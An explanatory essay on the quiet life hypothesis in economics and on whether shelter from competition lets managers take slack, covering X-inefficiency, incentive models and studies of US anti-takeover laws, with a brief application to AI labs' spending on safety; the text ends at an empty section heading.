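# The quiet life hypothesis: what sheltered managers do with slack, and whether AI labs would spend their rents on safety

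## What is the quiet life hypothesis, and what counts as slack?

The quiet life hypothesis is the claim in economics that managers who face little competition take part of their firm's profits as ease, caution or comfort instead of money. When a firm earns more than it needs to survive, the person who decides how to use the surplus often does not own the firm. The hypothesis gets its name from the British economist John Hicks, who wrote in a 1935 survey of monopoly theory that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." Economists have since looked for the quiet life in banks, mines, hospitals and companies that the law shields from hostile takeover.

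### What Hicks argued

Hicks's sentence ends a short argument, which Alchian and Kessel (1962) reproduce in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*. A monopolist's profit curve is often nearly flat around the most profitable output, so producing moderately too much or too little costs little. Suppose buyers will pay 100 − q per unit when the monopolist sells q units, and each unit costs 20 to make. Profit is then (80 − q) × q, which peaks at 1,600 when q is 40. A monopolist who sells only 36 units, a tenth too few, still earns 1,584, or 99% of the maximum. Getting the last 1% takes trouble, which Hicks counted among the "subjective costs" of running a business. He thought these costs would often rise sharply for people in monopolistic positions, who would therefore not bother to get very near the maximum.

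The argument is weaker than its fame suggests. A competitive firm with rising costs also has a profit curve that is flat near the top, so it too loses little from a small error in output. The passage distinguishes monopolists only by a guess about the sort of people who hold monopolies, and Alchian and Kessel remark that the conclusion does not follow from the theory around it. A flat curve also limits losses only from errors in output. A firm that hires ten clerks too many loses all their wages, however flat the curve. Simon and Rashid, in *The Effect of Numbers upon Competitive Effort*, complain that "competitors try harder" is an explanation economists would never accept for prices. Economists later developed formal models of managerial effort to fill this gap.

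### Rent, slack and who pays for it

Rent is profit above what keeps capital and people in a business. If a firm has revenue of 100 a year and could make its product for 90, including the return its investors require, its rent is 10. Rent often comes from market power, the ability to keep price above cost without losing most customers, but a mine with unusually rich ore also earns rent.

Managerial slack is resources or effort that managers could turn into profit but use for something else or leave unused. If the managers in the example let costs rise to 94.5, slack is 4.5 and shareholders see a rent of 5.5. Rent and slack are different, because a firm that earns a large rent has no slack if it hands all of that rent to shareholders. A firm with no rent can maintain slack only until its money runs out, unless somebody covers its losses.

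Whether managers take slack depends as much on who loses the profit as on how large the rent is. Economists call the person who keeps what is left after everyone else has been paid the residual claimant. A shopkeeper who owns the shop is a residual claimant, and so bears the full loss of profit from closing early. In a large company the shareholders are the residual claimants but hired managers make the decisions, an arrangement known as the separation of ownership from control. A manager who owns 1% of the shares and passes up $100 of profit for an easier life loses only $1. Directors can dismiss such a manager, and an outside bidder can buy the company and do the same. Protection from such removal is called entrenchment. Market power gives a company enough profit to cover slack, but managers can keep taking it only if the owners are inattentive or powerless.

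### Why waste can cost more than high prices

Slack would be a minor topic if the main harm from sheltered firms came through their prices. For a long time economists measured the harm that way. A price above cost drives off some buyers who would have paid more than the product cost to make, and nobody gains what those buyers lose. Let the margin m be the gap between price and cost as a share of price, and let the elasticity be the percentage by which sales fall when price rises by 1%. Sales are then lower by about elasticity × m, and each lost sale destroys on average half the margin, which gives

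loss ≈ ½ × elasticity × m² × revenue.

For the firm above, with an elasticity of 1 and m = 0.1, the loss is 0.5. Waste of 5% on costs of 90 is 4.5, nine times as much. The formula squares the margin, which reduces 0.1 to 0.01, while waste counts in full on every unit the firm makes.

The result depends on the margin and the elasticity. With the same elasticity and the same 5% waste, the loss from high prices exceeds the waste once the margin passes roughly 27%. The elasticity matters even more. A firm that sets its own price to maximise profit at a 10% margin must face an elasticity of about 10, and the formula then gives a loss of 5, slightly more than the waste. An elasticity of 1 suits an industry where all sellers charge the margin, so buyers cannot avoid it by switching. Slack therefore matters more than high prices in many plausible cases, but not in all.

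The economist Harvey Leibenstein built a research programme on this contrast. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), he collected estimates of what monopoly pricing and tariffs cost whole economies. Arnold Harberger had put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07% of national product, and another study had put it at 0.01%. Even on deliberately large assumptions (half of national output in monopolised industries, prices 20% too high, an elasticity of 1.5), the loss came to 1.5%. Leibenstein then asked whether a lack of competitive pressure could raise costs by 0.3% in a third of the economy's industries. That would cost 0.1% of output, as much as many of the pricing estimates.

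Leibenstein used the term "X-inefficiency" for producing at a higher cost than the firm's technology and inputs allow. Much of the evidence came from advisers sent by the International Labour Organization to factories in Asia and Israel. They rearranged plant layouts, changed work methods and controlled waste, mostly without new capital, and unit costs often fell by more than 25%. In Egypt, one oil refinery had nearly double the labour productivity of another less than half a mile away for many years, until new managers began to improve the worse one with the same workforce. Leibenstein's explanation was that labour contracts don't fully specify effort, that nobody fully knows what a given set of inputs can produce, and that some inputs, especially management knowledge, can't be bought by everyone on equal terms. Where competitive pressure is light, people use this freedom to reduce strain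 and have better relations with colleagues.

Leibenstein called this evidence "spotty" and conceded that nobody had shown the factories to be typical. The results are also sorted by country and remedy, with no measure of how much competition each factory faced. They are therefore good evidence that waste exists, but they only weakly support the claim that shelter from competition causes it.

Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, counts about 300 empirical studies and reports that firms on average operate about 20% short of best practice. He also cites an estimate that X-inefficiency costs perhaps 4% of GDP, which would be 40 to 400 times the loss from distorted prices. Frantz is sympathetic to the idea, but admits that the researchers rarely tested the psychological causes. Leibenstein's own retrospective, *This Week's Citation Classic*, gave a lower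 ratio of as much as 30 times, and only "at times".

### Waste, or output nobody measured?

George Stigler, a leading defender of standard price theory, attacked the idea of X-efficiency in a 1976 article. *What is X efficiency?* (2016) summarises his argument that differences in information and problems in contracts between owners and managers can explain why costs vary, so economists should study those before they blame "waste". He also argued that people who appear to waste resources may be maximising something other than the firm's output, such as leisure. For example, long breaks in a workshop give workers more rest, but the accounts show only the lower output.

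In *Microeconomics and the X-Efficiency Theory* (1980), Leibenstein quotes Eleanor Dulles's memories of a New York hairnet factory around 1920, whose owner took the money but never visited. Dulles devised a scheme under which workers who raised production by 50% would earn 30 to 40% more, and they took to it. If production rose as planned, labour cost per hairnet fell by only 7 to 13%, because the workers were paid for their extra effort. That fall is a fairer measure of what the owner's absence had cost than the 50% rise in output. The rest of the apparent waste was the easier pace the workers had enjoyed.

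Stigler's argument is flawed because it can explain anything. *X-Efficiency and Technical Efficiency* grants that one can always suppose the observer has missed what people are maximising, but calls this an "easy escape route into non-falsifiable hypothesizing". Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, accused Stigler of ultimately relying on nonscientific appeals. Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, concludes that the two men mostly talked at cross purposes because they could not agree on definitions.

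Some of Leibenstein's evidence bears on the dispute. When the international advisers returned to some factories in India and Pakistan after a year or more, they found that managers had gone back to the old methods. Ignorance is a poor explanation, since the managers had already seen the better methods at work. They may have disliked the supervision the new methods required, which fits the facts and is an explanation both men could have claimed.

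Stigler's objection reduces the social loss but not the slack, so it matters less for the question of who gets the rent. Suppose the managers in the example get comforts worth 3 to them from the 4.5 of slack. Society has then wasted 1.5, but the shareholders are still 4.5 poorer.

### Managers as buyers of comfort

Alchian and Kessel had offered a way around this quarrel before it began. They assumed that a manager maximises utility rather than profit, where utility means the satisfaction that comes from money, leisure, prestige, pleasant colleagues and whatever else the manager values. That assumption would be empty on its own, so they added the ordinary law of demand, under which people take more of something when they have to give up less for it. A sheltered manager may therefore choose more comfort than other managers because he has to give up less for it, without being any lazier than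 they are.

Monopoly alone does not lower the price of comfort. If anyone may buy a monopoly, whoever can extract the most money from it will bid the most, and competition for ownership will put as much pressure on its managers as competition for customers would. Alchian and Kessel allowed an exception for assets nobody can sell, such as Bing Crosby's voice. They argued that a limit on the profit owners can take home does lower the price of comfort. An electric utility whose regulator permits a return of about 6% gains nothing from a cost saving that would push it above the limit, so inefficiency becomes "a free good". They extended the reasoning to unregulated giants such as General Motors, arguing that very high profits invite antitrust action.

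Their list of what managers would buy includes lavish offices, big expense accounts, shorter hours, agreeable staff, secure jobs, and administrative routines that reduce the strain on executives. It also includes larger company gifts to education, science and charity, which competitive firms value just as much but have to pay for in full. These comforts should shrink when inflation pushes a utility's profits below its permitted return, because the utility then bears the cost of every extravagance. This makes the prediction easier to test.

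Gary Becker, in a comment printed with the paper, gave a numerical example of this trade. A firm with 100 dollars of capital could earn 10 a year as an unrestrained monopolist, but the government caps its money income at 5. Its owner takes another 3 in comforts, for a total income of 8, and so recovers only part of the 5 that the cap removed. Money that can be spend only inside the business buys less satisfaction than money that can be spent freely, which is why owners who can take cash usually do. Becker also applied the argument to firms whose managers don't own them. Managers with complete control would pay themselves the profits, but managers whom shareholders can dismiss for openly enriching themselves have reason to take their reward in forms that are harder to see.

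The paper's only statistical test concerns an ugly use of slack, discrimination against Jews in hiring. Among 352 Harvard Business School graduates, 36% were Jewish. Of the 74 who worked in two relatively sheltered groups of industries (transport, communications and utilities; finance, insurance and real estate), fewer than 18% were. Alchian and Kessel inferred that indulging a prejudice, like buying a thick office carpet, costs a manager less where extra profit is out of reach. The gap is far too large to be chance, but old hiring customs in banking and insurance could have produced it without any cap on profits. Even so, the example is a reminder that managers may use slack to indulge any taste they have, including prejudice.

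### What managers can do with slack

Hicks had in mind managers who use slack to make life easier, by working shorter hours, quarrelling less and leaving costs unchecked. Managers may also use it to be cautious, keeping familiar methods and turning down projects that could fail in public. The term "quiet life" covers both uses, since in each case managers avoid effort, conflict and hard decisions. As an example of caution, Leibenstein cites American copper mines, where electric locomotives offered a cost saving of 67% and came into use in the mid-1920s, but still made up less than a third of the locomotives at work by 1940. Old engines that still ran may account for part of the delay. Managers who enjoy running something large may do nearly the opposite and engage in empire building, expanding the firm beyond the size that profit would justify. Managers may also take slack as pay and perks,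 or spend it on causes they care about, as with the gifts to science and charity. An idle manager and an empire builder can cost shareholders the same amount even though one invests too little and the other too much, so proof that slack exists is not enough to tell how managers use it.

The list matters for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because each use of slack would affect safety differently. A lab with money to spare and weak pressure from rivals might delay a risky release out of caution, or it might use the money to train larger models sooner. Its leaders might fund safety research because they care about it, which would make safety a managerial amenity, something managers enjoy for its own sake and buy more of when they have slack. But much safety work is tedious or unwelcome, such as repeated testing or telling colleagues that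 a product is not ready. That work is an effortful duty, a task managers find hard or unpleasant and do less of when pressure falls. Easing competition between labs would tend to raise spending on safety where it is an amenity and lower it where it is a duty.

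## Why would competition make managers work harder?

The forecast about AI labs assumes that competition puts managers under pressure. Economists have had trouble explaining why it would, though most people find it obvious. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in a well-known 1976 paper on conflicts between owners and managers, denied that monopoly makes those conflicts worse. Holmstrom and Tirole (1987) set out their argument in *The Theory of the Firm*. Owners pay for the easy life that managers enjoy, and a dollar of waste costs them a dollar with or without competition, so the owners of a monopoly have as much reason to stop it as the owners of a competitive firm.

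An answer to Jensen and Meckling has to involve something that competition changes other than the owners' wish to cut waste. Owners may learn more about their managers by watching rival firms, managers may have more to fear, and effort may become more or less profitable. Economists have modelled all three effects, and competition does not always make managers work harder in these models.

### When rivals' costs fall too

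Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, modelled competition as acting on managers through the price of the product. In his model, owners run some of the firms in an industry and hired managers run the rest. All firms share some costs, such as the price of energy, so when one firm's costs fall, the others' fall too. Managers see their costs before deciding how hard to work. Shareholders see only profit, so they base the manager's pay on it. Managers need a minimum income, which they get by delivering a certain profit, and they place no value on money above that minimum. A manager whose costs turn out to be low therefore works just hard enough to reach the profit target, and uses the rest of the gain to work less.

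Suppose such a manager sells 100 units at $10 each. With full effort, each unit costs $8 to make, so the profit is $200, exactly the target. Cheaper energy then lowers that cost to $7. If only this firm's costs fall, the price stays at $10. Full effort would earn $300, so the manager can waste $100 and still meet the target. If every firm's costs fall, the owner-run firms expand and push the price down, say to $9.20. Full effort would then earn $220, so the manager can waste only $20. Hart concluded that average slack is lower under competition than in a monopoly with the same kind of manager.

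All the pressure comes from the owner-run firms, which respond to lower costs by producing more. If every firm had a manager like this one, each manager would use the saving to work less, and the price would not fall. The model also assumes that shareholders ignore the price when they set pay. Otherwise, they could infer from a fall in price that costs had dropped across the industry, and raise the target. Holmstrom and Tirole found this assumption hard to defend as a description of real firms, though it does isolate the effect of the market from that of a clever contract.

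Hart's assumption about money was a more serious problem. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, assumed that managers value extra pay and found that competition can then increase slack. Hart's managers don't value pay above a minimum income, so they work harder only when competition threatens that minimum. If managers want more money, shareholders can pay them to work harder, and a lower product price changes the terms of that deal as well as squeezing the manager. Scharfstein's assumption is more realistic, since few executives stop caring about money once they have enough to live on. But he did not claim that competition generally increases slack. He concluded that economists did not yet understand how competition affects incentives.

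### A monopolist has nobody to compare

A rival can also serve as a yardstick. *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* (Farrell 2001), a short paper written in 1983 and never quite finished, uses this idea to explain why a monopoly's owners might put up with slack they dislike. In its model, a firm can make its product with either of two techniques, each of which has low costs with probability p and high costs otherwise. The manager can pick one at random, or take the trouble to investigate one, keeping it if its costs are low and switching to the other if they are high. Investigating raises the chance of low costs from p to p(2 − p), or from 50% to 75% when p is one half.

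Shareholders cannot see whether the manager investigated, so they can only pay more when costs turn out low. This is a crude reward, because low costs may be luck, and a manager who does investigate may find that both techniques are expensive. Farrell's managers dislike risk (each doubling of pay adds the same amount to their satisfaction), so shareholders have to compensate them for the gamble as well as for the work. Let the pay of a manager who never investigates be 1. When p is one half and the trouble of investigating is moderate, a monopoly must pay about 2.1 on average to get the manager to investigate. When p is 0.1 and the trouble is twice as great, investigating raises the odds of low costs only from 10% to 19%. The reward for low costs must then be about 22,000, which brings average pay to roughly 4,200, more than most shareholders would think a cheaper technique is worth.

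Now there is a second firm, whose manager chooses between the same two techniques and investigates. If either technique is cheap, a manager who investigates will find it, and so will the rival. A diligent manager therefore never has high costs while the rival has low ones, but an idle manager sometimes does. Shareholders can threaten a ruinous penalty for having higher costs than the rival, knowing that a diligent manager will never suffer it. They no longer have to pay the manager extra for bearing risk, and average pay falls to 1.65 in the first case and 2.72 in the second.

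This answers Jensen and Meckling. Owners of monopolies may want effort just as much as other owners, but they have to pay more for it. Farrell acknowledged that the result is perfect because the example is simple. It also requires that the managers do not collude and that rivals face the same problem, because comparing a steelmaker's manager with a baker's would reveal little about either. Farrell suspected that in a richer model the quality of the rivals would matter too, so one industry might become efficient while an identical one became slothful.

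Comparison with rivals can make managers work harder even without any contract. Holmstrom and Tirole describe a model in which nobody knows how able a manager is, and future employers judge ability by results. The manager works hard to avoid a poor evaluation, and works harder when results are a clearer sign of ability. Rivals' results make the sign clearer because they show how much of a good or bad year was due to conditions that every firm faced.

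Judging managers against their rivals also has drawbacks. An executive whose pay depends only on beating rivals has no reason to care about anything that affects the whole industry, and may invest badly as a result. Holmstrom and Tirole also suggest that managers who expect to be compared with others will stay close to what those others are doing, and they give the heavy bank lending to poor countries before the 1980s debt crisis as a possible example. Competition could therefore make managers less idle but more cautious, and caution is also a form of the quiet life.

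### Fear of closure and thinner profits

Managers may also work harder because they fear for their jobs. Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, described two opposing effects of competition. More rivals make the firm more likely to go out of business, which gives the manager a reason to work. They also reduce the firm's profits, which may give the owner less reason to pay for that work.

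An example shows how the two effects interact. It simplifies Schmidt's model, in which owners cannot observe effort directly and have to reward results. Here the owner just pays a bonus to a manager who works hard. Hard work costs the manager 12, measured in money, and losing the job would cost 20. If hard work makes closure less likely, the manager already gains something from it and will accept a smaller bonus:

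bonus needed = 12 − 20 × fall in closure risk.

| Firms in the market | Fall in closure risk from effort | Bonus needed | Value of effort to the owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 12 | 10 | No effort |
| Two | 0.3 | 6 | 8 | Effort |
| Eight | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | No effort |

The monopoly is safe whatever the manager does, so the owner would have to pay the manager 12 for effort worth only 10. With two firms, the manager fears for the firm and will work hard for half as much, so the owner pays 6 to gain 8. With eight firms, the manager is more frightened and asks for only 4, but profits are so thin that effort brings in just 3. In Schmidt's own example, effort also rises as the first rivals enter and falls once competition becomes too intense, though he identified circumstances in which more competition always reduces slack. The number of rivals alone does not determine whether managers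 work harder, because if effort were worth 5 to the owner of one of the eight firms, the owner would pay for it and the last row of the table would change.

Fear of closure motivates managers only to the extent that their effort reduces the risk, however high the risk is. In the example, a manager would work without a bonus only if effort reduced the probability of closure by at least 0.6. On this account, managers whose firm will probably fail whatever they do have no more reason to work than managers whose firm cannot fail.

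Losing sales to rivals weakens a firm's incentive to cut costs, because a saving on each unit is worth less when the firm sells fewer units. Saving $1 a unit earns $100 for a monopoly that sells 100 units, but only $50 once a rival has taken half the market. Competition also strengthens the incentive, because a firm with lower costs can win customers from its rivals. *Competition and Incentives* (Schmidt, Fey and Thoma, 2017) cites a broad comparison of market models by the economist Xavier Vives, who found that the loss of sales nearly always outweighs the chance to win customers, so each firm tends to spend less on cutting costs as the number of firms rises.

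They then show that hiring a manager does not reverse this. Suppose success in cutting costs would add 40 to profit, and the cost of effort rises with the square of the chance of success. For one choice of effort cost, an owner who did the work personally would aim for a 40% chance. A hired manager with no savings cannot pay a fine for failure, so the owner has to offer a bonus for success. The best bonus for the owner is 20, half the gain, and it leads the manager to aim for only a 20% chance. If more rivals cut the gain from 40 to 20, the owner would aim for 20% and the manager for 10%. The hired manager always works half as hard as the owner would, and both work less hard when success is worth less.

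In the table, the monopoly's owner chooses to let the manager rest because effort costs more than it brings in. Ivars (2026), in *Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets*, generalizes this point in a model of two firms with no threat of closure. The best kind of bonus depends on what one manager's result reveals about the other's effort. If both firms tend to have good years together, owners should reward a manager for outdoing the rival. Whether they should offer a bonus at all depends on the profits at stake. Ivars argues that the quiet life works through profitability. Farrell's example shows that information matters too, because owners will often decide against inducing effort when doing so is very expensive.

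### Income, size and the right to enter

*The Effects of Competition on Executive Behavior* (Hermalin, 1992) considers what happens when competition makes executives poorer. Most people buy more comfort as their income rises and less as it falls. If ease on the job is like other comforts in this respect, an executive who expects to earn less will take less of it. Alchian and Kessel's reasoning depended instead on how much profit a manager gives up for each comfort. The change in income is one of four effects of competition that Hermalin identified, any of which might increase or reduce effort. He concluded that theory offers "no definitive defense" of the belief that competition disciplines executives.

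Competition also changes which firms exist. *Competition, Risk, and Managerial Incentives* (Raith 2003) assumes that firms can enter and leave freely. When customers come to see products as closer substitutes, margins shrink and some firms leave. The survivors sell more, so each dollar saved per unit earns them more, and they give their managers stronger incentives to cut costs. A larger market also strengthens these incentives, while cheaper entry weakens them because it fills the industry with smaller firms. In Raith's model, managers therefore work harder when "more competition" means fiercer rivalry among a few large firms, but less hard when it means a larger number of small ones.

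Even this result depends on the details. Dam and Robinson-Cortés (2020), in *Executive compensation and competitive pressure in the product market*, assume that established firms set their output before newcomers do. Newcomers hold back if they expect to face a low-cost rival, so established firms gain from making their managers work hard, and they gain more as the number of newcomers grows. The assumption suits industries where capacity takes time to build, such as airlines. Without it, Dam and Robinson-Cortés say, firms lose this reason to push their managers.

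Etro (2026), in *Moral Hazard and Competitive Paradoxes*, found that managers may work harder when owners observe them less accurately. Poor information makes incentive pay expensive, since managers want compensation for the risk of bad luck, and this can keep some firms out of the industry. The remaining firms are larger, so they gain more from lowering costs. Under other assumptions about costs and demand, poor information reduces effort, which is the usual result. In Etro's main example, a larger market attracts more firms but leaves effort unchanged, contrary to what Raith found.

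### Can slack survive competition?

In the 1950s Armen Alchian, Milton Friedman and George Stigler made a stronger claim that does not depend on managers' incentives. Giroud and Mueller (2007) test it against takeover laws in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* and summarise it as the view that slack cannot exist, or survive, in competitive industries. On this view, firms with needlessly high costs lose money and close, so the survivors look as if their managers had set out to maximise profit, whatever the managers wanted. The economist Frederic Scherer described the argument as a variant of Darwin's natural selection and called it the "ultimate weapon" of economists when critics question whether firms really maximise profit.

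If the argument is right, shareholders in competitive industries hardly need boards, takeovers or clever contracts. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny disagreed in a 1997 survey of corporate governance, the arrangements by which investors control managers. In a passage that Giroud and Mueller quote, they accepted that competition is probably the most powerful force for efficiency in the world, but doubted that it could solve the problem of governance alone.

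Their doubt is reasonable, because managers can keep wasting part of investors' return for years after competition has removed the firm's rent. Suppose competition reduces the revenue of the firm in the earlier example to 90 a year, the amount for which it could make its product. That 90 includes the 10 that investors require as a return on machinery they have already paid for. If managers waste 4.5, investors receive only 5.5. They regret having invested, but closing the firm would leave them with used machines and no income. The firm can therefore keep going until the machines wear out and nobody will pay for new ones.

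Selection also requires some rivals to have less slack. If every firm in an industry has the same slack, the price will cover it and none of them will fail, at least until someone enters with lower costs. A mine with rich ore can waste part of its advantage and still undercut its neighbours, and a firm whose backers cover its losses can survive without covering its costs. The survival argument is most convincing where newcomers can enter easily and firms must often return to investors who insist on a profit. Elsewhere, competition still limits slack, but the limit may be high.

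### What theory leaves to evidence

Whether competition reduces slack depends on facts that theory alone cannot establish. The models make different assumptions about how similar rivals' costs are, how much managers want extra money, how much a manager's effort improves the firm's chance of survival, and whether tougher competition leaves firms larger or smaller. Each assumption is plausible in some settings. The models also leave out motives unrelated to pay or dismissal, such as the wish not to be beaten.

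Schmidt and colleagues tested for that wish in a laboratory experiment. Their subjects played managers who could spend money to improve their chance of cutting costs, in markets with one, two or four firms. The experimenters set the bonuses so that the financial reward for effort would be the same in all three markets if everyone played as theory predicts. Subjects still put in significantly more effort with rivals than without. They put in slightly less with three rivals than with one, though that difference could be due to chance. The actual rewards were not quite equal, because subjects did not play exactly as predicted.

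A second experiment removed that flaw. One player in a two-firm market saw the other's effort before choosing, while a monopolist faced the same odds and payments with no other person involved. Average effort was again higher with a rival, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, players worked harder when their rival had worked hard, while monopolists facing equally unfavourable odds worked less. This would make sense if people dislike falling behind. The experiment shows that a rival can affect effort without changing anybody's pay, but a short game for small sums cannot show how strong the effect is in a company.

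In data from real industries, the stakes are real, but the number of rivals depends partly on how well managers work. A slack firm attracts competitors, while an efficient one may drive them out and then appear in the data as a monopoly with a hard-working manager. Many monopolies are also state-owned or tightly regulated, and may attract different people than competitive firms do. A more reliable test needs a change in managers' protection that the firms did not cause. American states came close to providing one in the 1980s, when they passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder in both competitive and concentrated industries.

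## What did managers do when US states shielded them from takeovers?

In the 1980s, raiders bought American companies against the managers' wishes, often borrowing most of the price and selling some of the companies' assets to repay the lenders. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed business combination laws. Once a raider's stake passed a set threshold, these laws blocked mergers and large asset sales between the raider and the company, usually for three to five years, unless the board had approved the raider beforehand. Without access to the assets, a raider would struggle to repay the debt, so the laws seemed to give managers with a friendly board something close to a veto over takeovers.

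Legislatures often passed these laws for a single company. The insurer Aetna promoted one of Connecticut's takeover laws, and executives of the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's. Most of the firms the laws covered had not asked for them, so their protection was largely accidental, whereas a firm that adopts its own takeover defences may do so because its managers expect trouble.

### Two plants in New York

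A firm's takeover law depends on where it is incorporated, which may have little to do with where it operates. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, built their study on this gap. Imagine two factories in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by a firm incorporated in California. Delaware passed a business combination law in 1988 and California never did. Both factories face the same local recessions and the same labour market, but only the Delaware firm's managers gain protection. The estimate is

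effect of the law = change at the Delaware firm's plant − change at the California firm's plant.

If wages rise by 5% at the Delaware firm's plant and by 4% at the California firm's, the estimated effect is one percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if wages at the two plants would have changed by the same percentage without the law.

Bertrand and Mullainathan applied it to Census Bureau records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995. The data had about 224,000 yearly observations on plants owned by roughly 1,000 listed companies, about three-quarters of which had plants in more than one state. Their computers couldn't handle a separate control for every state in every year, so they controlled for the average outcome at other plants in the same state and year.

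### Higher wages, fewer closures, fewer openings

The table gives their main estimates for all firms and for three narrower samples, which they used to check whether the results depended on one group of firms or years.

| Outcome | All firms | Without Delaware firms | Only states that passed a law | 1987–95 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wage | +1.3% | +1.0% | +0.6% | +0.7% |
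| Yearly chance that a firm closes or sells a plant | −2.5 points | −2.5 points | −2.1 points | −1.7 points |
| Yearly chance that a plant is newly built or bought | −1.9 points | −1.4 points | −2.5 points | −1.4 points |
| Productivity rank within the industry, out of 100 | −1.3 places | −1.3 places | −0.8 places | −1.3 places |

The most striking changes were in plants. In a normal year, firms closed or sold about 9% of their plants, and about 6.5% were new to the firm. Both rates fell by more than a quarter under the laws. Shutdowns and new construction each fell by about one percentage point. These declines are better evidence that managers changed their behavior than the drop in plant sales between firms, which could have happened just because the laws reduced takeovers.

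Protected managers closed fewer plants and opened fewer new ones, and Bertrand and Mullainathan saw Hicks's quiet life in this pattern. Closing a plant means confronting unions, laying people off and dealing with the plant's own managers. Opening one means finding a good project, perhaps learning a new industry, and upsetting the balance of power inside the firm. Managers who wanted a bigger company would have opened more plants, but the number of plants, the capital stock, employment and output did not change significantly.

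Managers may also have raised wages to avoid conflict with workers. The rise for production workers was small, and in the sample limited to states that passed a law it could be due to chance. Pay at head offices and other administrative sites rose by about 4%. The number of people working there rose by roughly 9 to 12%, which was the only sign of empire building in the study. However, these office records cover only four years and don't show where the offices were, so the study could not compare offices within one state to estimate the larger pay rise.

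Efficiency seems to have fallen slightly. A plant with the median productivity in its industry would have dropped about one percentile. Return on capital, which averaged 21%, fell by 0.8 percentage points. But when the analysis allows large and small plants to have good and bad years at different times, the estimated fall in return on capital is only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The fall in productivity is still present after the same adjustment, so the study's evidence is stronger for a loss of efficiency than for a loss of profit.

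Wages, closures and productivity barely moved in the year before a law and changed more as time passed, as expected if the laws caused the changes. But a year before their state passed a law, firms were 1.7 percentage points more likely than usual to open or buy a plant, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan were reassured that openings had not fallen early. However, a sound comparison should show no gap before the law, so firms in these states may already have been on a different trend from firms elsewhere.

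### Competition as a substitute for raiders

Giroud and Mueller used the same 30 laws to test whether the laws had less effect on firms that faced strong competition, a question Bertrand and Mullainathan had left open. They measured each industry's concentration by adding the squares of its firms' market shares, which gives 0.1 for ten equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. In the 2007 version of their study, return on assets (operating income as a share of total assets) fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points after a law passed. The drop was 0.1 points in the least concentrated fifth of industries and 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth.

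The costs of materials, wages and overheads rose after the laws, but only in industries with weak competition, while investment didn't change. Giroud and Mueller inferred that managers who faced neither takeovers nor strong competitors had stopped haggling with suppliers, unions and their own departments. Investors seem to have expected something similar. When newspapers first reported the laws, share prices hardly moved in the most competitive third of industries, but fell by 0.44% in the middle third and 0.67% in the most concentrated third.

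The results show only that managers in competitive industries took no extra slack when the threat of takeover receded. Giroud and Mueller thought they supported the stronger claim that slack cannot survive competition, but these managers may have had slack all along that neither takeovers nor competition had removed. The measure of concentration is also rough because it counts only the sales of listed companies, so an industry full of private or foreign rivals can look like a near-monopoly.

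### Safer deals, fewer patents, longer lives

Todd Gormley and David Matsa used the same laws to study whether protected managers were more cautious. In *Playing It Safe?* (2016), they found that these managers made their firms' share prices less volatile and financial distress less likely, partly by buying companies in other lines of business. Share prices tended to fall when managers announced these purchases, which were most common where managers personally had the most to gain from lower risk. Diversifying in this way protects a manager's job but does little for shareholders, who can spread their risk by holding shares in many firms. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found no increase in diversification, though their plant records covered only manufacturing.

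Julian Atanassov reported in 2013 that firms covered by a business combination law produced fewer patents, and that later patents cited theirs less often. The drop in patents fits the cautious form of the quiet life and counts against a popular argument for the laws, that managers free from raiders would invest more for the long term.

Managers also benefited personally from the laws. In earlier work, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that chief executives' pay rose at protected firms, especially where no large shareholder sat on the board. Mark Borgschulte and co-authors estimated in *CEO Stress, Aging, and Death* (2025) that protection by a takeover law added about two years to a chief executive's life, while a severe industry downturn took away about one. This is an unusual measure of what the quiet life might be worth to a manager. It does not show that these executives worked less or wasted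 more, since a job can become less frightening without involving less work.

### The defence that managers already had

All this research assumes that the laws made managers harder to remove. Catan and Kahan (2014) argued in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* that the laws made little difference, because most boards already had a much stronger defence, the poison pill. This gives every shareholder except the raider the right to buy shares at a discount once the raider's stake passes a threshold, typically 10 to 20%.

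Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and a raider buys 20 of them. The pill lets the other holders buy one new share at $5 for each of the 80 they own. Once they do, the company is worth $1,400, spread over 180 shares, or about $7.78 a share. The raider's stake has shrunk from 20% to 11%, and its value has fallen from $200 to about $156. A board can set harsher terms, and because it can adopt a pill at short notice without asking shareholders, a company is protected even before it has one. According to Catan and Kahan, nobody had ever taken over a company while a pill of this kind was in force.

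Delaware, where about half of all listed American companies are incorporated, confirmed in 1985 that poison pills were legal and passed its business combination law in 1988. The economists' studies treat 1988 as the year Delaware's managers became safe from takeovers, although those managers had already been able to use pills for about three years.

A raider can get round a poison pill by persuading shareholders to elect a new board, which then cancels it. The new board can also approve the raider's acquisition under a business combination law, so the law adds little protection beyond the pill. Catan and Kahan found seven hostile bids in which the target was protected by a takeover law but could not use a pill, and the law did not stop the raider in any of them.

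There is little evidence on how the laws affected the number of takeover bids. A 1988 study found that takeover attempts rose 48% less in states that passed anti-takeover laws, but its data end in 1986, when poison pills were still new. A 1995 study by Robert Comment and William Schwert found little sign that the laws reduced bids.

The argument has some gaps outside Delaware. Between 1986 and 1989, courts applying the laws of several states, including New York and New Jersey, ruled against the type of pill in the example or cast doubt on it. A business combination law could have added some protection in those states until their legislatures endorsed pills, which all of them had done by 1990. Catan and Kahan replied that an older type of pill was legally safer and did much the same job as the new laws. That pill let shareholders buy shares in the raider's company at a discount if the raider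 later forced a merger.

### Wrong dates and forgotten laws

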